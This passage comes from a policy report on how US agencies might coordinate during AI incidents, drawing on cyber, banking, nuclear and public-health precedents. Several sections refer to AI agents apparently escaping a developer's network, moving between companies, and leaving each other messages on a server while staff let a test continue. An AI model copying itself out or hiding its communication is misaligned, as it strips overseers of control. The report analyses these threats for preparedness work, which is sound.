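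A similar group could help if an AI agent copied itself to rented computers, because cloud companies and domain registries could cut it off much faster than a court could. The group's job would probably be harder, though, because a capable agent could change its route if one was blocked, while the worm followed a fixed formula that researchers could run in advance.

### What remains in December 2026

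PPD-41 still appears to be in force, so officials could form a unified coordination group today. But the agencies and arrangements it relies on are weaker than they were in 2021.

An internal report obtained by Cybersecurity Dive counted at least 998 CISA employees who had quit, been laid off or moved since the start of the Trump administration, 65 of them through forced reassignments to other agencies. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) reports that CISA is now trying to hire hundreds of people while its latest budget request proposes further cuts. The president's nominee to run CISA, Michael LoSapio of the data company Palantir, gave senators only general answers about how he would restore its abilities, according to *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026).

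Hiring can restore headcount fairly quickly, but new staff won't know whom to call at the FBI or a power company. The same is true of new leaders. On the day of LoSapio's hearing, it emerged that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was leaving after clashing with other officials over AI security (Geller's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, 2026).

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the government. The act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035, DiMolfetta (2026) writes in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing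 law through defense authorization*.

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal because he wants it to include limits on officials' contacts with social media companies. Democrats won both houses in November and will take over the committee in January.

The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen much change in sharing. However, he had noticed fewer alerts from CISA and thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. Daniel believes the act's definitions could already cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in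 which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. The act is better suited to sharing the addresses an escaped agent contacted than to sharing an engineer's worry that agents are leaving each other messages.

The administration also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which let companies and officials plan together in confidence. Its replacement, Anchor-CI, was not yet running in early November, according to Starks's *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (2026).

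Nobody now has the job of reviewing major cyber incidents for the whole government. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts, after the SolarWinds hack. Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone networks. The board could not compel witnesses, some members worked for companies with a stake in the results, and it never reviewed SolarWinds, although Biden had ordered it to start there. A bipartisan bill introduced in November 2026 would create a new board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

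The response plan is out of date. CISA published a draft update for comment in December 2024 and does not seem to have finished it. The 2016 version still assigns victim assistance to an operations centre that CISA has since absorbed, and intelligence to the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the intelligence director, announced that she would fold the latter's work into other parts of her office. Her successor, Jay Clayton, still formally leads on intelligence and also chairs the White House's AI task force, so he could connect the two roles, but it is less clear who would do the daily analysis.

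### Does a group have to exist before the crisis?

Chatham House, a London policy institute, studied past crises for lessons about AI and concluded that crises seldom produce new arrangements for governing a problem and more often bring existing ones into use. It therefore advises governments to prepare draft agreements, keep technical experts in contact with each other and give AI safety institutes a formal role in crisis response.

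The cyber cases partly support this. The SolarWinds group used a structure that was four years old. The Conficker group formed after the worm had started to spread, but many of its members already knew and trusted each other from earlier work on malicious software. In 2017, when the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals, Marcus Hutchins, a researcher outside government, stopped much of its spread by registering a web address he had found in its code. Chatham House says contacts between technical experts, who could work outside ordinary diplomacy, played an important part in that response.

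New groups can form during a crisis, at least when the emergency lasts for weeks and the right people can find each other. The Conficker group had from November to April to organize. If an AI agent were moving between companies within hours, responders would have to rely on the contacts they already had.

Chatham House also suggests rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes, which already test models together and have agreements with developers. Such teams would be useful if a model caused trouble in several countries at once. But the institutes are small, and their political support varies, as CAISI's troubles with the White House showed.

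An American standing group for AI incidents could begin with about 20 named people: duty officers from the FBI, CISA, the NSA and CAISI, security leads from the main developers, and their counterparts at the largest cloud companies and at sites such as Hugging Face. They would hold a short call every two weeks to discuss minor cases. If the group had existed by 13 July, Hugging Face could have described the intruder's servers that day to everyone who might recognise them.

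The group would need a few things that the Conficker experts lacked. The government would have to promise to answer each report within a day, even if only to say that the FBI has seen nothing similar. Members would need legal protection, because rival companies that discuss when to pause their models could face an antitrust complaint. Each member would also need a deputy, and somebody would have to update the membership list as people changed jobs.

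Members of a group like this would depend on each other's goodwill, and officials might hesitate to recommend a penalty for a company they had worked with every fortnight. That is a reason to leave enforcement to people outside the group. Smaller developers could also be excluded, even though an incident could start with one of them.

### The weekend of 10 to 12 March 2023

A standing group helps people share information, but it doesn't settle who may take a costly decision that affects everyone. American banking law, for example, specifies who may decide to protect a failed bank's customers beyond the normal deposit insurance limit.

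The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000. Since 1991 it has had to handle each failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, so customers may lose some of the money they hold above the insured limit. The law allows an exception if the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury Secretary then consults the President and decides.

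The run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), where many technology companies kept their cash, tested the rule. About 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. On Wednesday 8 March, it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day.

| Time (US Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday, early morning | SVB expects customers to withdraw another $100 billion that day |
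| Friday, before noon | California's regulator closes the bank, and the FDIC takes it over |
| Friday, around midday | The FDIC promises insured customers their money by Monday, and the others a first payment within a week |
| Friday afternoon | Customers of Signature Bank in New York withdraw about a fifth of its deposits |
| Saturday | The FDIC looks for a buyer while officials discuss the risk to other banks |
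| Sunday morning | Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen rules out a bailout of SVB's owners on television, but says she is working on help for its depositors |
| Sunday afternoon | With no acceptable buyer, both boards support the exception unanimously, and Yellen approves it after consulting President Biden |
| Sunday, 6:15 p.m. | The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announce that all depositors at SVB and Signature will be able to use all their money on Monday |
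| Monday morning | SVB reopens under FDIC control |

The FDIC's board had five members and the Federal Reserve's had six, and at least eight people across the two boards had to agree before Yellen could act. The decision still took only a weekend, largely because nobody had to argue about who should make it. The law specified who would decide and what test they had to apply, and it limited them to one narrow question, which both boards could consider on the same afternoon. Everyone also understood the deadline, because Asian markets would open on Sunday evening and American banks on Monday morning.

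The FDIC could also carry out the decision. It already controlled the bank, it had more than $100 billion in its insurance fund, and its staff had closed hundreds of banks since 2008. Some of the officials knew the rule from the 2008 financial crisis, when the government first used it. They also had regular contact, because the heads of two other banking regulators sit on the FDIC's board.

The two-thirds threshold was more robust than a unanimity requirement, because one FDIC board member and two at the Federal Reserve could have been unreachable or opposed without blocking the exception.

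### What the rule could not do

The weekend's decision stopped a panic that supervisors might have prevented. In an April 2023 review, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, found that supervisors had not fully appreciated SVB's weaknesses as it grew and had not done enough to make the bank fix those they found. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. A good decision rule for the end of a crisis does little about early warnings that nobody acts on, such as those at OpenAI in May and June 2026.

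The bank was also not ready to use emergency borrowing. Banks can borrow from the Federal Reserve against their bonds, but SVB did not test its arrangements for doing so in 2022, and on its last full day it could not move enough assets into place in time. A company's emergency shutdown for an AI system could fail in the same way if nobody has tested it.

Some critics think the decision itself was wrong. Companies that had put hundreds of millions of dollars in one bank lost nothing, which may make others careless. The FDIC later charged banks about $16 billion to cover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature. The Friday announcement may also have made things worse by showing large depositors everywhere that they could be locked out of their accounts. The FDIC could not have promised more that day, because the exception still needed several approvals. Getting them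 took two days, during which Signature also failed.

### A consent rule for stopping an AI system

Congress could write a similar rule for ordering a developer to stop a model or an experiment for 72 hours. The order might need approval from two of three officials, for example the heads of CAISI and CISA and the Deputy Attorney General, and then the Commerce Secretary's signature. The law would have to state a test, such as strong evidence that the system is acting outside its operator's control and could soon cause serious harm. A judge would have to approve any extension, and GAO could review each order afterwards, as it does when the government uses the banking exception.

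The number of officials who must consent matters more than it may seem. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the three officials judges independently and has a 90% chance of answering within an hour and approving a justified order, and a 10% chance of approving an unjustified one. If *p* is the chance that one official approves, the chance that at least two of the three approve is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

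| Consents needed | Justified order passes | Unjustified order passes |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

With these figures, requiring two of three officials to approve an order looks like the best compromise. Requiring all three would block more than a quarter of justified orders, mostly because an official was asleep or on a plane. Named deputies would reduce this problem. But officials who all read the same mistaken memo would make the same error, so at least one should have technical staff who can check the evidence.

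A rule like this might have delayed Commerce's June 2026 order to Anthropic by a few hours, but it would have required a second opinion and given the company a stated test to dispute.

Banking is an imperfect comparison. Markets close for the weekend, but an AI agent keeps working, so the developer would still have to be the first to stop it. The FDIC can take over and run a bank, and supervisors can usually see its accounts, but agencies lack the staff and logs to do the same with a frontier developer. A consent rule would therefore be most useful for slower decisions, such as whether to withdraw a model from all customers or let a developer restart its agents over another agency's objection.

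Companies might also lobby whichever official seemed easiest to persuade. With three officials in three departments, a developer would have to win over two of them, rather than one, to block an order.

### Devices from nuclear safety, public health and cybersecurity

Agencies and companies would still need to know each other's plans before anyone gives an order. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens when prevention fails. Mengesha points out that these policies set triggers for a company's own safeguards, but outsiders can seldom learn from them how the company would respond to a crisis. A developer, a cloud company and an agency could then have their first serious conversation during the emergency.

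Mengesha proposes to adapt three devices from other fields. Each has a mixed record:

| Device | How it works now | AI equivalent | What it would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector lead, from cybersecurity | One agency convenes the companies in each critical industry | One agency convenes developers and cloud companies | Staff who understand models, and a budget |
| Timed notification, from public health | Countries must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it | Developers report a suspected loss of control within a day, before they know the cause | A legal duty, and a desk that is always staffed |
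| Common severity scale, from nuclear safety | Countries rate nuclear events from 0 to 7 | All developers grade incidents on one scale | Agreed examples for each level, and someone who can correct a grade |

A sector lead can convene companies but may lack the power to compel them to act. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency, the lead for water systems, told states to check utilities' cybersecurity during regular inspections. Several states and water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction within the year.

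The health rules did not ensure early openness about Covid-19. The WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website and from online reports. The rules do let the WHO act on such sources and ask the country to respond within 24 hours. This power would be worth copying for AI incidents, since Hugging Face detected the July break-in days before OpenAI did.

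Ratings can also lag behind events. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at 4 on 12 March 2011, raised it to 5 six days later, and did not raise it to 7, the highest level, until a month after the tsunami. The International Atomic Energy Agency intends the scale for explaining accidents to the public, and emergency crews do not use it to decide how to respond. An AI scale should perhaps separate public communication from response decisions, so that responders can act on a rough first rating without publicly committing the developer to it.

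Mengesha thinks AI will be harder than any of these fields. Its harms do not fall into neat categories. For example, a cyberattack might disable a biology laboratory's safety systems. Nuclear and health officials built their systems over decades by learning from accidents, but AI incidents may move too fast or do too much damage for anyone to learn that way.

The paper's main proposal is a registry of planned responses. A public authority would keep a list of scenarios, such as a model that has copied itself out of its developer's network but has not improved itself. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do and which resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the filings for gaps. It might find that a developer expects the cloud company to cut off an escaped model, while the cloud company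 is waiting for an order from the FBI.

Mengesha suggests that disclosure might improve coordination a good deal, even without binding commitments. The paper cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a disaster. People contributed much less when they did not know how much was needed, and Mengesha attributes part of this to doubt about what others would do. This is a reasonable argument for letting each organisation see the others' plans, but the experiments used small stakes and simple choices and did not test a registry.

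Companies would have good reasons to keep their filings vague. A precise promise limits what managers can do later, and a court could treat a broken one as evidence of negligence. Mengesha would therefore give companies with good plans easier access to government contracts or public computing power, and would have companies post bonds that they lose if they fail to act when their own trigger is met. Somebody would have to establish that the trigger had been met, and would again face the problem of getting the developer's logs.

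Agencies would also have to file, and this may be the most useful part of the proposal. It would take little effort for the FBI, CISA, the NSA and CAISI to write down whom each would call in the first hour after a developer reports an escape. If two of them each name the other as the agency in charge, officials can settle the matter that week.

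## What plans and exercises for AI incidents have found

In July 2025 the White House made preparing for AI incidents an official goal. The federal government does not appear to have published a plan since then for what each agency should do in an incident, though it may have a secret or internal one. Most of the public material is guidance for companies, proposals from researchers and a few exercises. Most of the government's exercises dealt with attackers breaking into computer systems, not with AI agents escaping from their developers.

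### Federal planning since July 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan aimed to limit the damage to critical services if AI systems fail, by adding AI to the procedures that incident-response teams already follow. NIST was to update standards and work with industry on "fly-away kits", the equipment a team takes to a victim's site. The plan also called for changes to CISA's playbooks so that an agency's security chief would consult its chief AI officer and CAISI during an incident, but it did not name a lead agency. Raunak and Cihon quoted the plan's main passages at NIST's workshop in May 2026.

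Adding to existing procedures saves time because responders already know them. But those procedures, like PPD-41, are designed for attacks on computer systems, so they work less well for control incidents.

Ten months after the plan came out, NIST was still asking at the workshop whether its existing guidance was sufficient. Its separate recommendations on attacks and on harm were still only planned. The agenda included talks from industry and civil society, a panel on roles and responsibilities for AI agents, and small-group discussions of what works and what fails, but no rehearsal of a response. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October cover some of these topics, but they are written for companies.

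DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, reported that CISA has also written guidance telling its staff that senior officials will need to know the main threats, how prepared the country is, and what CISA can do about those threats. This may help CISA act quickly, but the FBI or a developer cannot plan around a document it has not seen. The main public plan that agencies could adapt is still the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016.

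### What researchers have proposed

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, described the problem two years before the break-in at Hugging Face. They examined three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system speeds up AI research until its developer loses control of it, a foreign power steals a model's weights, and a company releases a model that helps people make biological weapons. For each, they asked whether the federal government could detect the threat, alert senior officials and respond.

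They expected problems at every step. A developer that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test had no duty to report it. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why skill at AI research was a security threat. Officials had also only recently begun to think about many of these scenarios. Some of the paper's proposals have since made progress:

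| Proposal in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Interview developers' staff regularly and place inspectors inside the companies | No federal inspectors; outside researchers such as METR visit by invitation |
| Staff a hotline with AI security experts | The White House task force is building a reporting system |
| Create an AI emergency preparedness office | The task force does some of this work, but mostly advises |
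| Write response plans with clear triggers | Voluntary practices for companies; apparently no public federal plan |
| Hold regular drills | CISA held two AI exercises in 2024; it is unclear what has followed |
| Settle which agency does what | The June 2026 order divides up the testing of models, but not the response |

In 2024, an order by President Biden required AI developers to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and state laws and voluntary federal guidance have only partly replaced it.

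Three reports in the autumn of 2025 made more detailed proposals. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued in September that the British government lacked the legal powers to handle an AI emergency. It wanted officials to be able to compel companies to share information and to restrict access to a model. In October the research organisation RAND published an outline for responding to a loss of control, presented in its title as a starting point for a plan. The outline covered how to detect, escalate and contain such an incident.

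The third report, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, came in November from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In it, Egan, Michaels and Withers called the AI Action Plan a high-level blueprint that left open which authorities agencies would use. They recommended making CAISI the government-wide lead on AI risks, holding regular exercises with companies and nonprofits, and reviewing each incident afterwards. They also wanted the United States to discuss real-time response with other countries, including adversaries. A year later, the White House has kept CAISI out of some of its meetings, and a board to review AI incidents has been proposed in a bill in Congress but not created.

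### China's plan and the international picture

China has gone further in naming AI as a possible cause of national emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025 a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that run generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the same four phases as China's response to natural disasters: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

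Zhang and colleagues found that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its measures for reducing catastrophic risk remain underdeveloped. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards for models that have them.

Few countries seem to practise together. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. It found that 16 had fairly stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, but only about 40% had them for emergency response and review. Seven had them for warning other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. The method would miss secret plans and could count published plans that nobody has tested.

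### What governments and companies have rehearsed

The exercises below varied in size, but most were discussions. In-Q-Tel, an investment company funded by US intelligence agencies, designed the shortest one. Brennen (2026) described it in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* at NIST's workshop.

| Exercise | Participants | Problem | Did agencies have to act in real time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Storm IX, April 2024 | More than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations | Hackers exploit badly configured cloud services | Partly: three days of live play, but not all of the federal response |
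| CISA tabletop, June 2024 | More than 50 AI experts from government and industry | A cyber incident involving an AI system | No: a four-hour discussion |
| CISA tabletop, September 2024 | Specialists from US agencies, companies and foreign governments | An AI cyber incident in financial services | No: a discussion |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency game, 2025 | Players acting as the president's senior security advisers | Cyberattacks by AI agents of uncertain origin | No: they debated what to do |
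| In-Q-Tel's role play | Staff of organisations that use AI | A biased tool for detecting faked videos | No: it lasts 60 minutes, but does not test agencies together |
| AI companies' own exercises, 2026 | Company staff | The aftermath of a major AI disaster | Apparently no agencies took part |

CISA's two tabletop exercises led to a playbook in January 2025, with contributions from about 150 specialists. It explains what companies can voluntarily report about an AI security incident and how CISA would pass the information on. Its definition of such an incident, which Raunak and Cihon reproduced, covers events that endanger an AI system, other systems that it enables or creates, or the information on any of them. A stolen model clearly fits this definition, but an escaped agent that breaks into an unrelated firm does not fit well, because the AI system is the intruder.

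RAND's game more closely resembled a control incident. The players spent much of their discussion on who or what was behind the attacks, since a foreign government and a runaway AI agent would call for different responses. But they did not have to obtain a developer's logs or persuade a cloud company to switch off a server, so the game could not show how long either would take.

In-Q-Tel's Brennen says it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, so every system should have a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it. In-Q-Tel also analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional. The sample predates today's AI agents, and companies can often keep attacks quiet, but the finding suggests that exercises should not always feature a hostile hacker.

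The Cyber Storm IX exercise offers the best evidence on how agencies behave, although its scenario did not involve AI. Participants from 35 federal departments and agencies, more than 100 companies and 11 partner countries joined from their usual workplaces, according to CISA's after-action report, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024). In the scenario, a fictional group called the NS9 Snakes attacked them, mainly in the food and agriculture industry.

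CISA and its partners first rated the severity of the attack as "high", though some important agencies were too short of staff to contribute. An interagency group under the National Security Council then said an attack of this size should count as "severe", one level higher. It recommended a unified coordination group, but the players did not have enough time to see that group fully at work. The exercise therefore tested how agencies share and grade information much better than it tested how they divide up the response.

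Companies told CISA about the simulated attacks without knowing what the government would do with the information. Companies and public bodies both wanted to know what would happen once a coordination group formed. Although the policy behind these groups was nearly eight years old, CISA concluded that the federal arrangements were "not well understood".

CISA's finding on established relationships is also relevant to AI. Participants said they contacted people they already knew sooner and trusted them with more information. State officials preferred to deal with staff they knew at CISA's regional offices, and participants said a personal reply to a report would encourage people to send more detailed ones. CISA recommended that every organisation keep a "break glass" list of emergency contacts. These findings are participants' impressions, and the report does not measure how much faster a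 familiar contact responds. CISA has also lost about a third of its staff since then, so some of the people on such lists have probably left.

### What an exercise cannot show

People behave differently when they know they are in a drill. They have cleared their diaries, their deputies are awake, and no lawyer is telling them to stay silent. A developer's chief executive might readily agree to shut down a pretend model but hesitate to shut down a real one that paying customers depend on.

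The people who design plans and exercises also choose which emergencies to cover. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting preparations did not account for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. In the 2000s, the American government based a national list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

AI companies could make a similar mistake. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they are rehearsing for a political backlash. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) objects that such scenarios repeat an old storyline from cybersecurity debates, in which catastrophe is inevitable and the public panics. It also points out that news reports treat the scenario as evidence of the threat. The July break-in shows that some of the danger is real,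 but it caused no general panic. A company that practises only for a national blackout may be poorly prepared for a quiet intrusion at one software firm.

An exercise can reveal weaknesses that agencies don't fix before a real emergency. In July 2004 officials rehearsed their response to "Hurricane Pam", an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. They had not finished the resulting plan when Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later.

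### A test of 13 government capabilities

Planners can rely less on the disasters a designer happens to favour by choosing scenarios with a fixed method and asking what a government would need in each. Isaak Mengesha, who proposed the registry of planned responses, tried this with Collins and three other colleagues in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). They built a library of 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

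Within each class, the team varied three yes-or-no features, giving eight possible combinations. For loss of control, the features were whether a few actors or many have the AI capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has already improved itself. If several scenarios fitted one combination, the team chose a more severe one. This method lets readers see which features the team chose and argue for others, but it does not remove bias.

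The team then listed 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as "contain" and "deployed models". They planned to judge every capability in every scenario on five points:

- whether the scenario creates a need for it
- whether a competent government could improvise it in time
- whether the response would fail without it
- how effective it would be, on a scale of one to three
- how much harm it would do to others, also on a scale of one to three

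The full matrix has 65 × 28 = 1,820 combinations. The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each. They describe the numbers as illustrative.

Of the 13 capabilities, 12 generally needed preparation before the crisis. The gap between what a response required and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control (62%), followed by concentration of power (57%), biological threats (38%) and cyberattacks (36%). This pattern is plausible because governments already have health agencies and cyber teams, but hardly any officials have had to contain an AI system.

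In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters considered 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable at the same time. If that is right, a government that had prepared 11 of the 12 could still fail. The government would also have reason to rehearse the whole response, since separate drills for reporting, legal orders and containment would not show whether the three work together. But raters may call a capability indispensable because they cannot think of a substitute, and responders in a real crisis might improvise one.

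The ranking of capabilities depended on what counted as useful. Under the broadest rule, a capability counted as useful in a scenario if it was at least partly effective and did not severely harm others. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under this rule and near the top under most others. Under the strictest rule on effectiveness, only capabilities that could change the course of the crisis counted. Mobilising institutions then fell to 0.04, or about one of the 28 scenarios, while containing deployed models scored highest at 0.32, or about nine scenarios.

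The two results are compatible. Calling the right agencies together helps in nearly every crisis, but that doesn't stop the AI system. Somebody still has to contain it, and containment is decisive in fewer than a third of the scenarios. A government that practised only coordination might bring its agencies together and then have no way to stop the system, while one that invested only in containment might not learn in time which system to contain.

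The low score for mobilisation is more telling because the team rated each capability on the assumption that whatever it hands over to would work. They seldom thought mobilisation would change the outcome, even assuming that other responders could do their part.

Because most of the rules gave a similar ranking, Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments could start preparing before they agree on how much risk to accept. They recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which contacts with laboratories and allied regulators already exist. These steps take few resources, so weak evidence is enough to justify them, but a pilot with 13 capabilities and two raters is too small to base a budget on. The pilot also assumed a generally competent government, and it did not measure what any real government can do or require anyone to act.

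### Deciding in advance what triggers a response

The pilot does not say when a government should act. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to settle that in advance for incidents that might need an international response. Their framework takes an official through eight criteria in order:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system contribute to the incident? |
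| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as some do for military uses? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone take its weights, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries? |
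| 7. Permanence | Does lasting damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near-miss | Did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? |

The official then escalates the case, alerts other countries or discards it. The third criterion comes from public health, where countries must report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. It matters because a company that sees a model's weights leave its network usually cannot see what the thief does with them. California's SB 53 mostly applies only after harm has occurred. Incidents are also assessed one at a time under the law, which the fourth criterion is meant to avoid.

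The team applied the framework to ten past cases. It escalated five, produced alerts for two and discarded three. The escalated cases included a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's coding tool for espionage. One discarded case was an allegation that OpenAI did not warn the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The team discarded it at the first question because the AI system had not caused the attack, although a warning might have helped the police.

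The framework worked least well for harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. No single conversation would trigger a response, but a trigger based on the total would always be active. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set level. For AI, the trigger would be an unusual rise in the rate of harm, though developers would first have to agree on what to count.

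The framework was tested on only ten cases, by the same team that designed it. Other assessors might classify them differently, and the team recommends exercises with outside participants to find out.

The July break-in would probably qualify for immediate escalation as a loss of developer control, but that depends on the wording. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, so a company in its position could argue that it never lost control. In June its on-call staff saw agents using a server as a message board and decided to let the test continue, so they might well have answered "no" to the third question.

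No outsider could have corrected them, because only OpenAI had the logs. Gomez and colleagues found that in most other types of AI incident, developers also see the danger first and have the least incentive to report it. They consider this an argument for mandatory reporting.

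## Merging agencies, connecting them, or giving them more staff and powers

People who want to improve the government's response to AI incidents disagree about what is wrong with it. Some think too many agencies share the work and want to put one in charge. Others think overlapping agencies catch each other's mistakes, and would rather connect them better. A third group thinks the agencies have too few staff and powers for better coordination to make much difference.

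### Proposals for a lead AI agency

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, proposed in August 2026 that the government declare AI a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. There are 16 such sectors, and CISA already leads eight. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the new sector would cover AI models, data centres and chips. Companies in the sector could get federal help, often free, such as incident response and threat intelligence. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, favours CISA because it has experience with problems that cross industries. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted that any attempt to name a lead for AI security would start a turf war.

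According to Gold, much of the AI industry would prefer CAISI because it has technical expertise and agreements with the main developers. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them.

Members of Congress have proposed giving AI safety work to different departments. In 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed a new AI safety office in the Commerce Department. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models and bar developers that refused testing from releasing theirs. Gold reported that at least two major bipartisan AI safety bills were moving through Congress in August 2026.

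| Proposed lead | What it already has | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Contacts with infrastructure operators, directives to civilian agencies | Much experience of testing models, power over developers |
| CAISI | Model testers, agreements with developers | Enforcement powers, staff to help victims |
| Energy Department | National laboratories, supercomputers, scientists with clearances | Contacts with victims outside the energy industry |
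| A new authority | Whatever Congress gives it | Experienced staff, established contacts |

### What happened when Congress merged 22 agencies

The largest recent test of merging agencies was the creation of the Department of Homeland Security. Before 2002, more than 40 federal agencies worked on homeland security, according to *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012). The Homeland Security Act of November 2002 moved all or part of 22 agencies, with about 170,000 staff, into one department. Most of the agencies moved on 1 March 2003. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that setting up the department would cost about $3 billion over five years. GAO put the reorganisation on its list of high-risk federal programmes in 2003, and some of the department's management problems were still on the list 20 years later.

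The merger did help at the border. Travellers used to face separate inspectors for customs, immigration and agriculture, and now one agency does all three inspections. The inspectors were easy to combine because they already did similar work in the same buildings.

But the act left out the FBI and the CIA, although their failure to share what they knew about the hijackers was a main reason for the reform. None of the AI proposals would absorb the FBI or the NSA either, so a lead agency would still depend on them for criminal investigations and foreign intelligence.

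Freeman and Rossi call it "highly debatable" whether the merger made the government more efficient or effective. Agencies kept disputing who should investigate drug trafficking, which GAO found could duplicate investigations and endanger officers. A merger can move a dispute between departments into a single department without ending it. That may still be an improvement, because the secretary can then settle a dispute that only the White House could settle before.

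The reorganisation also displaced other work. FEMA, previously an independent agency whose director reported to the president, became part of a department that concentrated on terrorism. By 2005 it had lost much of its responsibility for preparedness. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress returned that work to FEMA and restricted the secretary's power to move it again. The Coast Guard, which the 2002 act had required the department to keep intact, performed far better than FEMA in the hurricane. This contrast is consistent with the view that reorganisation weakened FEMA, but does not prove it, because the Coast Guard also had its own helicopters and crews.

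Creating a coordinator had similar problems. The political scientist Amy Zegart wrote in the Los Angeles Times in 2006 (*Not so smart intelligence*) that the new post of Director of National Intelligence had set off "huge turf wars" instead of integrating the agencies. Officials had spent two years arguing about who would brief the president and who would staff assignments.

Large mergers are also rare. Freeman and Rossi note that Congress declined to merge the two main market regulators even after the 2008 financial crisis, and that the emergency after September 2001 made the Department of Homeland Security politically possible. A president cannot reorganise agencies on that scale without Congress. Congress would therefore be most likely to create a merged AI agency just after a disaster, when the agency's staff would be busiest.

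The history of the Department of Homeland Security is a stronger argument against merging agencies than against naming a lead agency. CISA or CAISI could take charge of AI incidents without any staff moving between agencies, and if the choice turned out badly, officials could reverse it much more easily than a merger.

### How overlap can catch mistakes

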